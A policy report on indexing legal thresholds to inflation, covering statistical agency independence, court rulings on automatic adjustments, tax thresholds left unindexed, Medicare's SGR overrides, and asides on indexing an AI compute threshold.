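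The people who compile the index and supply its data should also have nothing to gain from the result. Government statisticians only partly meet this condition, because they work for politicians who care about the figures. In 1971 the Secretary of Labor called a fall in unemployment "very significant", but officials at the Bureau of Labor Statistics called it "marginally significant". President Nixon had the official responsible moved to another job. Norwood later listened to the White House tapes and concluded that Nixon wanted to control what the staff said about the data but realized he probably could not change the data themselves.

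The affair led to stricter rules. Agencies now publish release dates in advance, only the president's economic advisers see major figures the afternoon before release, and political officials must wait before commenting (an hour under the original rules).

Cheating is difficult as well as unprofitable when an index has many independent inputs. The CPI uses roughly 100,000 prices and 8,000 rents collected each month (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A store that lied about the price of a coat would hardly move the index, whereas one bank on a panel of 16 could move LIBOR.

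It helps, too, if many other people use the index and would notice an error. Investors, unions and economists study the CPI closely, but they can miss errors for years. In 1978 the Bureau accidentally introduced a fault in how it combined prices, which added about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured inflation. An economist identified it in 1993, and the Bureau finished correcting it in 1996.

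The last condition is advance notice of changes, with an estimate of their effect. Britain's new clothing survey shows why the estimate matters. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *The Retail Prices Index*, nobody had foreseen that the survey would widen the gap between the two main price indexes.

The RPI met most of these conditions and still measured inflation poorly for years. The conditions make an index hard to rig, but correcting an honest mistake also requires someone with legal power to change the method or replace the index. People seem willing to accept a moderate error if nobody chose it for gain. Critics thought the CPI was too low during double-digit inflation and too high in the 1990s, but Congress kept using it throughout.

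### The Bureau of Labor Statistics since 2025

President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau, Erika McEntarfer, on August 1, 2025, after a weak jobs report that also cut the figures for the previous two months. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the report but offered no evidence. For an index that laws depend on, dismissing an official over the number itself is a more direct threat than punishing one for how he described a number, as Nixon had done.

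There is no sign that the figures have changed to suit the president. The Bureau has since reported months of job losses and a jump in inflation. Trump first nominated a critic of the Bureau to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the Bureau since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto had told senators that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Hours before the vote, the Bureau published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

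The price data behind the Consumer Price Index have deteriorated more visibly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *More information on CPI collection reductions* explains that it stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo in 2025 and suspended about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas. If the lost prices resembled the remaining ones, random error would grow by only about 8 percent, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

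The greater concern is how the Bureau fills gaps in its price data. When it has no prices for similar items in the same area, it uses a different area or a broader group of items. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports that this method supplied 9 percent of the estimated prices in February 2025 and 36 percent in August. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* gives 38 percent for October 2026. These are shares of the estimated prices only, and most of the index still comes from prices the Bureau collects. But the change has lasted more than a year, and readers know about it because the Bureau publishes the figures.

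The Bureau also has fewer people to catch mistakes. The administration disbanded the Bureau's outside advisory boards, and Mutikani cites an estimate that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Some weaknesses are older. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the Bureau needed better safeguards after it released inflation and jobs data at improper times in 2024.

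Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that the Bureau will announce it in advance, along with the supporting research. The value of such a promise became clear in July 2026, when a different agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, announced new ways of measuring the prices of investment advice, legal services and software. Walker (2026), in *Methodology Changes Could Make Inflation Look Better, Raising Public Skepticism*, reports that many economists considered the changes necessary. But the changes would lower measured inflation by about 0.2 points, and commentators expected the public to be suspicious. The merger thresholds should be barely affected, because they follow GNP in current dollars, which mostly does not depend on how the agency measures prices.

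Evidence about public trust is more limited. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) compared newspaper coverage of economic policy uncertainty in the weeks before and after McEntarfer's dismissal. Coverage rose sharply, and the paper estimated from earlier research that a rise of that size would reduce economic output by about $20 billion, compared with the Bureau's annual budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough because the index of news coverage counts articles about uncertainty and does not measure trust directly, and because the weak jobs report and new tariffs came in the same week and may have contributed to the rise.

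Erica Groshen, one of the researchers, led the Bureau from 2013 to 2017. She welcomed Matsumoto's nomination but worries about a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. If the administration applied the plan to statisticians, it could dismiss the people who calculate the index as easily as it dismissed their boss.

Investors still use the CPI. Swap dealers were arranging new contracts tied to it in November 2025, less than four months after the dismissal. Investors may still trust the index, or they may have nothing better to use, since the Treasury's inflation-linked bonds also follow it.

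## What have courts said about automatic adjustment?

The court decisions that matter most for automatic adjustment address whether a law may use a number from an outside source, whether a legislature may later cancel the adjustment, and who may calculate the number. They are not about whether an agency did the arithmetic correctly. For a disputed technical measurement, such as one of AI progress, the question of who may calculate it would probably be the hardest of the three.

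### Arithmetic and judgment

The Justice Department's *Legal Authority of the Department of the Treasury to Issue Regulations* (1992), a legal opinion about indexing investment gains, cites several cases in which taxpayers sought inflation adjustments. Congress had never granted these adjustments, so there was no official calculation to dispute. In 1976 the Tax Court rejected an "inflation loss deduction" of 10 percent of a household's income, because tax depends on the number of dollars earned, not on what they will buy. In 1986 other taxpayers tried to reduce their interest income by 13 percent, and a federal appeals court agreed with the government that their argument was frivolous. In 1987 the Tax Court upheld penalties against taxpayers who wanted to raise the purchase price of their property in line with inflation.

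A company suing over the merger threshold would have little to challenge. The statute fixes the base amount, the index and the base year, so the FTC chooses only which release of the GNP data to use and how to round. A company whose deal was slightly above the threshold could argue that a later GNP estimate would have raised the threshold above the deal's value, but the statute refers to the amount that the FTC published. Even a successful suit might move the threshold by only about $100,000.

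The FTC's redesigned merger form gave companies much more to object to. According to Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC’s 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026), the FTC estimated that the new form would take an average of 105 hours to complete, up from 37 for the old one. The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups sued in a federal court in Texas a month before the form took effect in February 2025. The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for reviewing a merger. On February 12, 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle ruled that the FTC had exceeded that authority, and he vacated the form.

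The FTC asked the judge to suspend the ruling during an appeal. According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), the agency argued that he had weighed the costs and benefits wrongly and should not have demanded evidence of an actual harmful merger that the new questions would have caught. The judge refused on February 18. The next day the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, put the ruling on hold while it considered the request. Morrison Foerster (2026) expected the hold to keep the new form in use until at least the end of the month.

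The 2026 merger thresholds took effect on February 17, in the middle of this dispute. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates and Sets Aside the New HSR Form* (2026), the ruling changed neither the thresholds nor the fees. The FTC issued both the thresholds and the form under the same Act, but Congress had already decided how to adjust the thresholds. The FTC had to decide what companies should disclose, so it had to defend its choice with reasons and evidence. OMB faced a similar risk when the October 2025 price index was missing, because any estimate it used to raise civil fines would have been its own judgment.

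### Borrowing a number from outside

In the 1960s, residents of Alhambra, a small city next to Los Angeles, proposed a local law on firefighters' pay. Each January the city manager would look up what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid firefighters of each rank, and Alhambra would have to pay at least the average of the two. The residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, but the city council refused to hold one. The council argued that the proposal would give the council's lawmaking power to officials in Los Angeles, whose decisions nobody in Alhambra could predict or control.

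The California Supreme Court, in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), ruled for the residents by five votes to two. It reasoned that the voters would themselves decide the important question, whether Alhambra should match its neighbors' pay, and that looking up that pay each year would only carry out their decision. The court considered this no different from tying pay to the cost of living, which it treated as plainly lawful.

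The court also wanted some protection against an abusive result, and found it in the two employers' motives. Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters whatever rate it set, so it had good reason not to set it too high. The court quoted a Wisconsin decision about a law that used private pharmaceutical reference works to define restricted drugs. The publishers wrote those works "independently of the statute and not in response to it", and Los Angeles likewise set its pay without regard to Alhambra.

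The court added that a law adjusting salaries for the cost of living must name a body that can reasonably be expected to measure it, such as the US Department of Labor. A legislature can therefore use another body's figure, but it has to choose that body with some care.

Justice Burke, dissenting, could have accepted an average taken from many cities, but not from two handpicked employers. Los Angeles had more than 2.7 million people and Alhambra had 64,500. The cities also differed in their buildings, fire risks and tax revenue, and the officials who set pay in Los Angeles were not accountable to Alhambra's voters. Burke may well have been right that this was a poor index. But voters can also approve a fixed salary that is too high, and the remedy in both cases is to change the law.

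A later case shows that the people who adopt a formula must have the power to set the number themselves. In 1988 voters in Pacifica, another California city, passed a measure guaranteeing fire captains at least the average top salary in five neighboring cities if pay talks with the firefighters' union broke down. AALRR's *California Appellate Court Rules that State Labor Law Preempts a Voter-Approved Measure* (2022) reports that an appeals court refused to enforce it. State law gave Pacifica's council alone the power to set pay, whereas Alhambra's charter gave its voters the same lawmaking powers as the council. The measure also conflicted with the state's bargaining rules.

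*Kugler* would matter directly if California indexed the compute threshold in its AI law, because the state's limits on delegation apply to the legislature as well as to cities. It does not bind federal courts, but the federal test is also fairly easy to meet. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a formula with a named index gives much more guidance than the test requires.

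### Indexing without the legislature

The 1992 Justice Department opinion dealt with an attempt to index capital gains for inflation by regulation. Capital gains are profits from selling property, shares or other assets. The Los Angeles Times (1992) gave the example of an investor who bought real estate for $100,000 and sold it ten years later for $150,000. The investor owed tax on the full $50,000, even though inflation accounted for much of it. If prices had risen 40 percent in that time, indexing would have raised the purchase price to $140,000 and cut the taxable gain to $10,000.

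The tax code measures a gain from the "cost" of the property. Lawyers for the National Chamber Foundation, a business group, argued that "cost" was ambiguous and that the Treasury could define it to include inflation. President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted to do this, but the Treasury's lawyers advised that the Treasury lacked the power, and the Justice Department agreed.

The opinion starts with the ordinary meaning of "cost." Someone who asks what a car cost wants to know the price paid, and would feel misled by an inflation-adjusted answer. Since 1914, the Treasury had defined cost as the price paid. Congress wrote that meaning into law at the end of the First World War, after a year in which prices had risen 18 percent. During the debate, a congressman complained that the tax would apply to gains caused by inflation, and the House rejected his proposed remedy.

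A second argument came from the rest of the tax code. Congress had explicitly indexed the tax brackets and at least eight other amounts, and had listed 25 adjustments to the cost of property without including inflation. The opinion inferred that when Congress wants to index an amount, it does so explicitly. Since 1978, one house or the other had approved indexing capital gains at least four times, but the final bill left it out each time.

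Indexing would also have made it impossible to calculate yearly deductions for an asset before it was sold. Businesses deduct part of an asset's cost each year as it wears out, and indexing would have made that cost depend on prices at the time of sale.

Fitzwater (1992) said in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Capital Gains Tax Regulations* that the White House was disappointed. Cooper and Colatriano (2013), two of the lawyers who had argued for indexing, still defended their view two decades later, though they recalled calling the question "close and difficult" at the time. Their case is weaker now because it relied heavily on *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so the Treasury would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one.

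The idea has returned anyway. *Conservatives eye using Treasury to index capital gains to inflation* (Halaschak, 2026) reported in July that some supporters wanted the Trump administration to act alone after Congress left indexing out of a budget bill. The White House was considering it again in early December, according to *White House again considers indexing capital gains for inflation* (Datoc, 2026). *Trump's Team Is Weighing an Investor Tax Break* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the possible cost at $1 trillion and describes the 1992 opinion as the obstacle. An administration can remove that obstacle because the opinion is the executive branch's own advice, not a court ruling, but anyone who sued could still use its arguments.

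The same arguments would apply to a fixed compute threshold in a US statute. An agency could not simply announce that "10²⁶ operations" means 10²⁶ operations adjusted for better algorithms.

### Canceling a promised adjustment

Most court rulings on whether Congress may cancel an automatic adjustment concern judges' pay. The Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office. In 1975 Congress gave judges the same yearly raises as other federal employees, but it blocked or reduced the judges' raise in each of the next four years. Thirteen judges sued, and in *United States v. Will* (1980) the US Supreme Court ruled on each year separately.

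| Raise due | Size | Law blocking or reducing it | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 1976 | 4.8% | Signed October 1, 1976 | Unconstitutional |
| October 1, 1977 | 7.1% | Signed July 11, 1977 | Valid |
| October 1, 1978 | 5.5% | Signed September 30, 1978 | Valid |
| October 1, 1979 | 12.9% | Signed October 12, 1979 | Unconstitutional |

The rulings depended entirely on timing. A raise became part of a judge's pay when it took effect, and until then Congress could cancel it. In 1978 Congress acted one day before the raise took effect. In 1976 the president signed the law during business hours on October 1, after the raise had taken effect at the start of that day. The government asked the Court to ignore parts of a day, a common practice in law, but the Court declined.

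The judges had argued that the formula was part of their pay. The Court replied that accepting this argument would let judges order Congress to carry out "an announced future intent", although the Constitution leaves the decision to Congress. It also cited the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where James Madison suggested tying judges' pay to the price of wheat. Gouverneur Morris objected that the value of wheat could change too, and the Convention left future raises to Congress. The Court thought Virginia's unhappy experience of paying its clergy in tobacco might have discouraged the delegates from using an index. The Court said it would be "particularly ironic" to hold Congress to an index when the framers had rejected one.

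Under the 1975 law, officials compared federal and private salaries and recommended a figure, but the president could propose a different one, so the adjustment was not fully automatic. In 1989 Congress adopted a more mechanical formula. Judges' raises would equal the latest yearly increase in the Employment Cost Index, a government measure of private-sector pay, minus half a percentage point. If private pay rose 3.4 percent, judges got 2.9 percent. The raise could not be below zero or above 5 percent, and judges got it only if other federal employees also got a raise.

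Congress blocked the judges' raises under this formula in four years during the 1990s, and judges went without them again in 2007 and 2010. Each missed raise reduced later salaries, because the formula added a percentage to the previous year's pay.

Six current and former judges sued, and in *Beer v. United States* (2012) the Federal Circuit ruled for them ten to two and awarded back pay from January 2003. The majority distinguished *Will* because the 1975 process had been too uncertain for anyone to rely on, while the 1989 formula was precise and used a published index. The 1989 law had also banned judges from taking speaking fees and limited their other outside earnings, and the court saw the automatic raises as what judges got in return. In 1987, 400 of the 935 federal judges had reported outside income. Congress could still drop the formula, but only for judges appointed later.

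Judge Dyk's dissent makes a strong case that *Will* had already settled the matter. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could repeal raises due "automatically pursuant to a formula previously enacted", as long as they had not yet taken effect. The majority's point about the bargain over outside income is fairer to the judges, but *Will* contains no exception for bargains. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Beer*, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2013, which left the tension between the two rulings unresolved.

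None of this gives companies a right to an indexed threshold. *Beer* depends on a clause that protects only judges, and no similar clause protects a merging company or an AI developer from a change in the law. Congress could freeze the merger formula or an indexed compute threshold at any time.

Timing would still matter if the change exposed people to penalties. *Will* cites an 1878 case in which the Supreme Court refused to allow a fine for breaking a law that the president signed later the same day. If a compute threshold fell on January 1, a developer could have to report an existing model from that date, but the government would struggle to fine it for not reporting the model in December.

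### Who may calculate the number

A private nonprofit company helps calculate a charge that appears on many American phone bills. Telecom companies pay a share of their revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and others. The share changes every quarter. As the Supreme Court describes the process, the nonprofit projects the fund's expenses, adds up the revenue that carriers expect, and sends both figures to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The share is roughly the projected expenses divided by the expected revenue, so if the fund needed $2 billion and carriers expected $8 billion in revenue, they would pay 25 percent. The actual rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 percent.

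Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had then passed that power to a private company. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit agreed, on the unusual theory that the two steps together violated the Constitution even if each was lawful alone.

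The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC used the company only for advice it was free to reject. SCOTUSblog also quotes Justice Kagan's statement that the FCC "is in control", since it approves the projections, uses them to calculate the rate and issues it. HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test, Is Constitutional* (2025) quotes the Court's description of the company as "broadly subordinate".

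The courts in *Kugler* and *Consumers' Research* allowed outsiders to supply a number for different reasons. In *Kugler*, Alhambra had no control over pay in Los Angeles, but Los Angeles set that pay for its own purposes. In *Consumers' Research*, the nonprofit company makes its projections only to set the charge, but the FCC can overrule it. A law would be much harder to defend if a private group produced a number specifically for that law and no official could reject it.

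Officials who control a number can also distort it, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did with a forecast of biofuel production. In 2007 Congress required refiners and fuel importers to buy rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant material such as switchgrass and farm waste. Nobody was yet producing it commercially, so Congress told the EPA to forecast production each year and, if the forecast fell below the required amount, to lower that amount to match. The EPA had to base its forecast on one by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency.

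| Year | Original requirement, million gallons (ethanol equivalent) | EIA forecast, million gallons | EPA forecast, million gallons | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | No figure in the ruling |

The oil industry's trade association challenged the 2012 forecast in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The EPA had written that it meant to balance uncertainty about production against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry". The D.C. Circuit held that a projection must be a prediction of what will actually happen, and that the EPA's own explanation showed it had failed to take "neutral aim at accuracy".

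The opinion defines the fault as an upward tilt, which a forecast has if its possible overestimates add up to more than its possible underestimates, with each weighted by its probability. Suppose production is equally likely to be 4 million or 10 million gallons. A forecast of 7 million is neutral, because it would be either 3 million too high or 3 million too low. A forecast of 8 million is tilted upward, because it would be either 4 million too high or 2 million too low.

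The tilt mattered because refiners had to buy fuel that might not exist or pay a penalty, and they could not make the producers succeed. The court parodied the policy: "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

The court allowed the EPA's forecasts to be wrong or imprecise, as long as the agency did not deliberately favor one answer. The EPA could depart from the EIA's figure, since Congress would not have asked for a second forecast if it wanted a copy of the first. It could also use the producers' own estimates if it treated them with caution, because hardly anyone else had the information. The court upheld a separate decision about other advanced biofuels, although the EPA had given no exact forecast for them.

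A measure of algorithmic efficiency for an AI threshold would be hard to fit within these rulings. If it were created for the law, it would lack the independence that protected Alhambra. If AI companies supplied the data, they could benefit from misreporting it because they would know which figures kept their models below the threshold, whereas Los Angeles had nothing to gain from misreporting firefighters' pay. An official would therefore have to check the number and be able to reject it. But experts disagree about how to measure efficiency, so the official would have to choose between methods. A company harmed by that choice could sue, as the merger and oil industries did.

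The biofuel ruling would also limit officials who worried about dangerous models and preferred the estimate that produced the lowest threshold, much as the EPA preferred the one that helped biofuel grow. The EPA lost partly because Congress had asked only for a projection, so a legislature that wants officials to favor safety in their estimates would have to write that into the statute.

A court could still reject a method that had survived an earlier lawsuit. Biofuel producers argued that the oil industry had sued too late, because the EPA had used the same approach the year before. The court disagreed because a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied". The EPA had forecast 6.6 million gallons for 2011 and producers had made none of it, so the agency needed a better reason to use the same method again.

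## When do legislatures leave thresholds unindexed, or switch indexing off?

Courts rarely stop a legislature from canceling an automatic adjustment, so an index lasts only as long as lawmakers accept its results. Legislatures never index some amounts, and what happens to them depends largely on how many people they catch and how suddenly.

### Two US taxes with fixed thresholds

In 1969 Congress created a minimum tax for people with high incomes who used deductions to avoid paying any tax. Under its successor, the alternative minimum tax (AMT), taxpayers calculate their tax twice and pay the higher amount. The second calculation allows fewer deductions but has a large exemption. The 1981 Act indexed the ordinary brackets but not the AMT exemption, so as incomes rose with prices, the second calculation gave the higher amount for more people.

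*The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (Lim and Rohaly 2009) reports that 20,000 taxpayers paid the tax in 1970 and estimates that 4 million would owe it for 2009. The 2009 figure was that low only because Congress had temporarily raised the exemption for a married couple to $70,950. If the exemption had dropped back to $45,000 in 2010, more than 27 million people would have owed the tax, nearly a third of all taxpayers. Among couples with two or more children and incomes between $75,000 and $100,000, the share owing it would have risen from 0.1 percent to 59 percent.

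Congress had also pushed more people onto the AMT by cutting ordinary income tax several times since 2001 without permanently changing the AMT. But Lim and Rohaly estimate that even without those cuts, 14.8 million households would have owed the AMT in 2010, mainly because Congress had not indexed it.

Congress dealt with this through temporary "patches". The Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for Congress, counts eight between 1999 and 2010. Many came at the last minute or applied retroactively, and *Most Serious Problems Alternative Minimum Tax* notes that they sometimes delayed refunds because the IRS had to update its systems. By 2012 the IRS had set up those systems assuming another patch would pass. Without one, roughly 34 million people would have owed the tax that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals*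 (2012).

As with ordinary tax indexing, official budget estimates made permanently indexing the alternative minimum tax (AMT) look extremely expensive, because they included revenue from tens of millions of people whom Congress kept exempting. One bill to patch the tax for 2012 and 2013 would have cost $132.2 billion, while permanent indexing would cost an estimated $1.816 trillion over ten years. Congress indexed the AMT in the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012, and 3.9 million people paid it in 2013, about as many as under the 2009 patch.

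In 2013, a 3.8 percent surtax on investment income took effect with fixed thresholds. It applies to single people with total incomes above $200,000 and couples above $250,000. The Congressional Research Service's *The 3.8% Net Investment Income Tax* (2023) reports that between 2013 and 2021, the number of payers rose from 3.1 million to 7.3 million and revenue rose from $16.5 billion to $59.8 billion. Inflation explains only part of the increase, because investment returns also grew. If the $200,000 threshold had followed the consumer price index (CPI-U) since 2014, it would have reached about $276,000 by September 2025.

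Congress has never patched the surtax. It gained about half a million payers a year, whereas each time an AMT patch expired, more than 20 million people stood to owe the AMT at once. Most surtax payers also owe fairly little. In 2019, about 70 percent of them had incomes between $200,000 and $500,000 and owed an average of $1,054. Entin's *Tax Indexing Turns 30* lists other amounts that remain fixed, including the income levels at which Social Security benefits become taxable.

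### Why a bank regulator indexed its old thresholds

Regulators also leave some thresholds unindexed. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, decided to index several of its own. Its *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* gives as the main reason that inflation was bringing smaller banks under rules meant for larger ones, although neither their real size nor their risks had changed.

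The rule first reset the old amounts. A bank now needs an independent annual audit if it has at least $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million, which roughly matches inflation. The threshold for extra checks on a bank's financial controls rose by more than inflation, from $1 billion to $5 billion. The FDIC chose $5 billion to cover about 7 percent of banks, the same share as when the requirement began. It therefore based the new amount on the share of banks covered, but tied later adjustments to consumer prices.

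Several banks and trade groups wanted the thresholds to follow gross domestic product (GDP), a measure of national output similar to GNP. Over three decades, GDP had grown by 299 percent and the FDIC's chosen price index by 111 percent. A $500 million threshold would have risen to about $2 billion if indexed to GDP and $1.06 billion if indexed to prices. The FDIC replied that its rules target banks of a certain size, not a certain share of the economy, and that statisticians often revise GDP. It also rejected an index based on the banking industry's own assets, because a few very large banks could dominate it and because real growth in the industry might bring risk.

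The thresholds will rise every two years from October 2027, or sooner if prices have risen more than 8 percent since the last adjustment. If prices fall, the thresholds will stay the same until prices pass their earlier level.

Most of the roughly 100 letters the FDIC received came from small banks, which generally supported the change. One commenter warned that raising many thresholds together could loosen protections against risk. The FDIC could act without Congress because it had set these amounts itself, but it could not change amounts written into statute, such as the $250 billion threshold for stress tests, which check whether a large bank could survive a crisis.

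### Britain's freeze

British law raises income tax thresholds with inflation each year unless the government legislates to stop it. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, explains in *Budget* (2025) that the previous government froze the thresholds for the tax years 2022/23 to 2027/28. In November 2025 the next government, from the rival party, extended the freeze to April 2031. Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget kept that date. Since April 2021, the tax-free allowance has been £12,570 and the 40 percent rate has started at £50,270.

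The consumer group Which? reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official budget forecaster, estimates that because of the whole freeze, an extra 5.2 million people will owe income tax, while 4.8 million will move up to the higher rate and 600,000 to the top rate. Suter's *The Reeves Freeze* cites an OBR forecast that the freeze will raise £56 billion a year by about 2030, including £12 billion from the latest extension.

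The cost to each person is much less striking. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Personal tax and benefits* (2025) estimates that in 2030–31 the extension will cost a basic-rate taxpayer £220 and a higher-rate taxpayer £600. Suter calculates that without the extension, the 40 percent rate would have started at £53,400 in 2031. Someone earning £52,000 would then have paid 20 percent on their last £1,730 of income. Under the freeze they pay 40 percent on it, which adds £346 to their bill.

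The Institute for Fiscal Studies points out that nobody knows exactly how much the extension will raise, because that depends on future inflation. If prices rose unexpectedly, the tax would increase without any further decision by Parliament.

The freeze is public knowledge, although newspapers call it a stealth tax. IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning* (2026) reports an OBR forecast that almost one in four taxpayers will pay the higher or top rate. According to Alencar's *OBR warns Healey* (2026), the OBR's David Miles told members of Parliament on November 4, 2026 that the freeze was one of three main reasons household incomes after tax would barely grow this decade. The freeze has remained in place despite this publicity. People who get a pay rise still usually take home more than before, and no government has had to announce a higher rate.

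### Canada's 3 percent rule

Canada kept its index but weakened it. From 1986 to 2000, tax brackets rose only by the amount of inflation above 3 percent. Inflation of 4 percent therefore raised the brackets by 1 percent, and inflation of 3 percent or less left them unchanged.

Inflation was below 3 percent for most of the 1990s, so the partial index effectively froze the brackets. Under such a rule, eight years of 2 percent inflation would raise prices by 17 percent without changing the brackets. A rule that passed on half of all inflation would also have raised revenue, but the brackets would still have risen with prices.

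### The repeal that never came

US tax indexing stayed in place despite similar pressure to repeal it. In March 1983, almost two years before indexing began, *Tax Indexing* warned that some members of Congress wanted to repeal it. About $98 billion in revenue from 1985 through 1988 was at stake. The idea returned after indexing began. A 1989 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Tax Indexing Is Back, but in Danger of a New Demise*, cites a CBO estimate that repeal would raise about $128 billion over five years. The Republican co-chair of a commission on the deficit thought suspending indexing had merit, but the article found no significant move for repeal in Congress.

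Indexing did pause in 1987 while Congress phased in new tax rates, and it resumed for the 1989 tax year.

Repeal probably failed partly because of how President Reagan had presented indexing. Entin recalls that Reagan told the country in 1981 that, without indexing, inflation would effectively repeal the tax cuts. Anyone who later proposed repeal was proposing to take back a tax cut, and the CBO published the amount. Repeal also needed the support of both houses of Congress and normally the president, whereas a British government with a majority can pass a freeze as one item in its Budget.

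### A formula that Congress overrode 17 times

Medicare, the US health program mainly for older people, pays doctors a fixed fee for each of more than 7,000 services. Fixed fees don't limit total spending, because doctors can provide more services or more expensive ones. In 1997 Congress tried to control the total with a formula called the sustainable growth rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* explains how it worked.

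The formula set a target for total spending on doctors' services, which grew each year with doctors' fees, the number of patients, real GDP per person and the effect of new laws. Officials compared actual spending with the target, both for the latest year and for the whole period since April 1996. If spending matched the target, fees rose in line with doctors' costs. If spending was lower, fees could rise by up to 3 percent more than that, and if it was higher, the formula could take off up to 7 percent. If costs rose by 2.5 percent, the maximum reduction would leave fees a little under 5 percent lower than the year before.

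A strong economy hid the problem at first. Fees rose 5.5 percent in 2000 and 5.0 percent in 2001, more than twice as fast as doctors' costs. Then economic growth slowed while spending accelerated, and in 2002 the formula cut fees by 4.8 percent. Congress allowed that cut but blocked every later one. It also replaced the yearly growth figure with a ten-year average, which made the target steadier but did not bring spending back below it.

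| Period | Cut under the formula | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4.4% | 1.4% increase |
| 2007 | 5.0% | No change |
| January–June 2008 | 10.1% | 0.5% increase |
| January–February 2010 | 21.3% | No change |
| 2012 | 27.4% | No change |
| 2013 | 26.5% | No change |
| January–March 2014 | 20.1% | 0.5% increase |

The cuts grew partly because Congress blocked them without raising the target. Every payment above the formula's level added to the excess that future cuts had to recover, and the 7 percent limit slowed that recovery. By 2006, recovering the excess would have taken more than ten years.

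From then on, Congress wrote each override so that, when it expired, officials would calculate fees as if it had never existed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) calls this the "cliff" approach. The canceled 5 percent cut of 2007 therefore came back in 2008 along with a new one of about 5.4 percent, for a combined cut of 10.1 percent. The 7 percent limit applied to each year's adjustment, so it no longer capped the total when several years' cuts arrived together.

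The cliff also made short overrides look cheap. Budget estimators assumed that fees would plunge as soon as an override ended, so each override seemed to cost money only while it lasted. Permanent repeal meant giving up all the assumed savings, just as indexing the AMT did. In 2007 CBO put the ten-year cost of freezing fees at $177.4 billion, and by July 2012 its estimate had risen to $273.3 billion.

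Congress passed 17 overrides between 2003 and April 2014, some lasting only a month. Three times an override expired before the next became law. Two of the gaps did no harm because Medicare must wait at least two weeks before paying a claim, but the third lasted most of June 2010, and Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

The formula also gave doctors little reason to order fewer tests, because it cut every doctor's fees by the same percentage. A doctor who ordered fewer lost income and still had their fees cut.

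Repeal became easier after spending on doctors slowed. By February 2013, CBO's estimate of the cost of a ten-year freeze had fallen to $138 billion. The Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal in April 2015, just in time to stop a 21.2 percent cut (Backer 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*). The president signed the law two days later (Hahn and Blom 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*). Fixed updates, written into the statute, replaced the formula (American Medical Association, *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*).

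### What helps an index last

These cases are too few and too different to show which cause matters most, but small steps seem to help indexing last. The merger threshold and the tax brackets usually move by a few percent a year, which gives few people a reason to lobby. But small steps are not enough, since Congress first overrode the Medicare formula when the cut was only 4.4 percent. The much larger cuts came later, as a result of the overrides.

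Who loses from an automatic adjustment, or from stopping it, matters more. Indexing tax brackets benefits most taxpayers, and indexing merger or bank thresholds benefits companies that would notice if it stopped. The Medicare formula took money from doctors, who are well organized, to produce savings that no individual taxpayer would notice. Judges also wanted their indexed raises, but there are few judges, and Congress repeatedly blocked the raises.

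Requiring a vote to switch off indexing protects it only if legislators would be embarrassed to cast that vote. Repealing US tax indexing would have meant voting for a tax increase, and Congress never did it. Overriding the Medicare formula spared doctors a pay cut, which was popular, and Congress did it 17 times. Britain's freeze also needed legislation, but one decision covered several years, and taxpayers bore most of the cost long after it.

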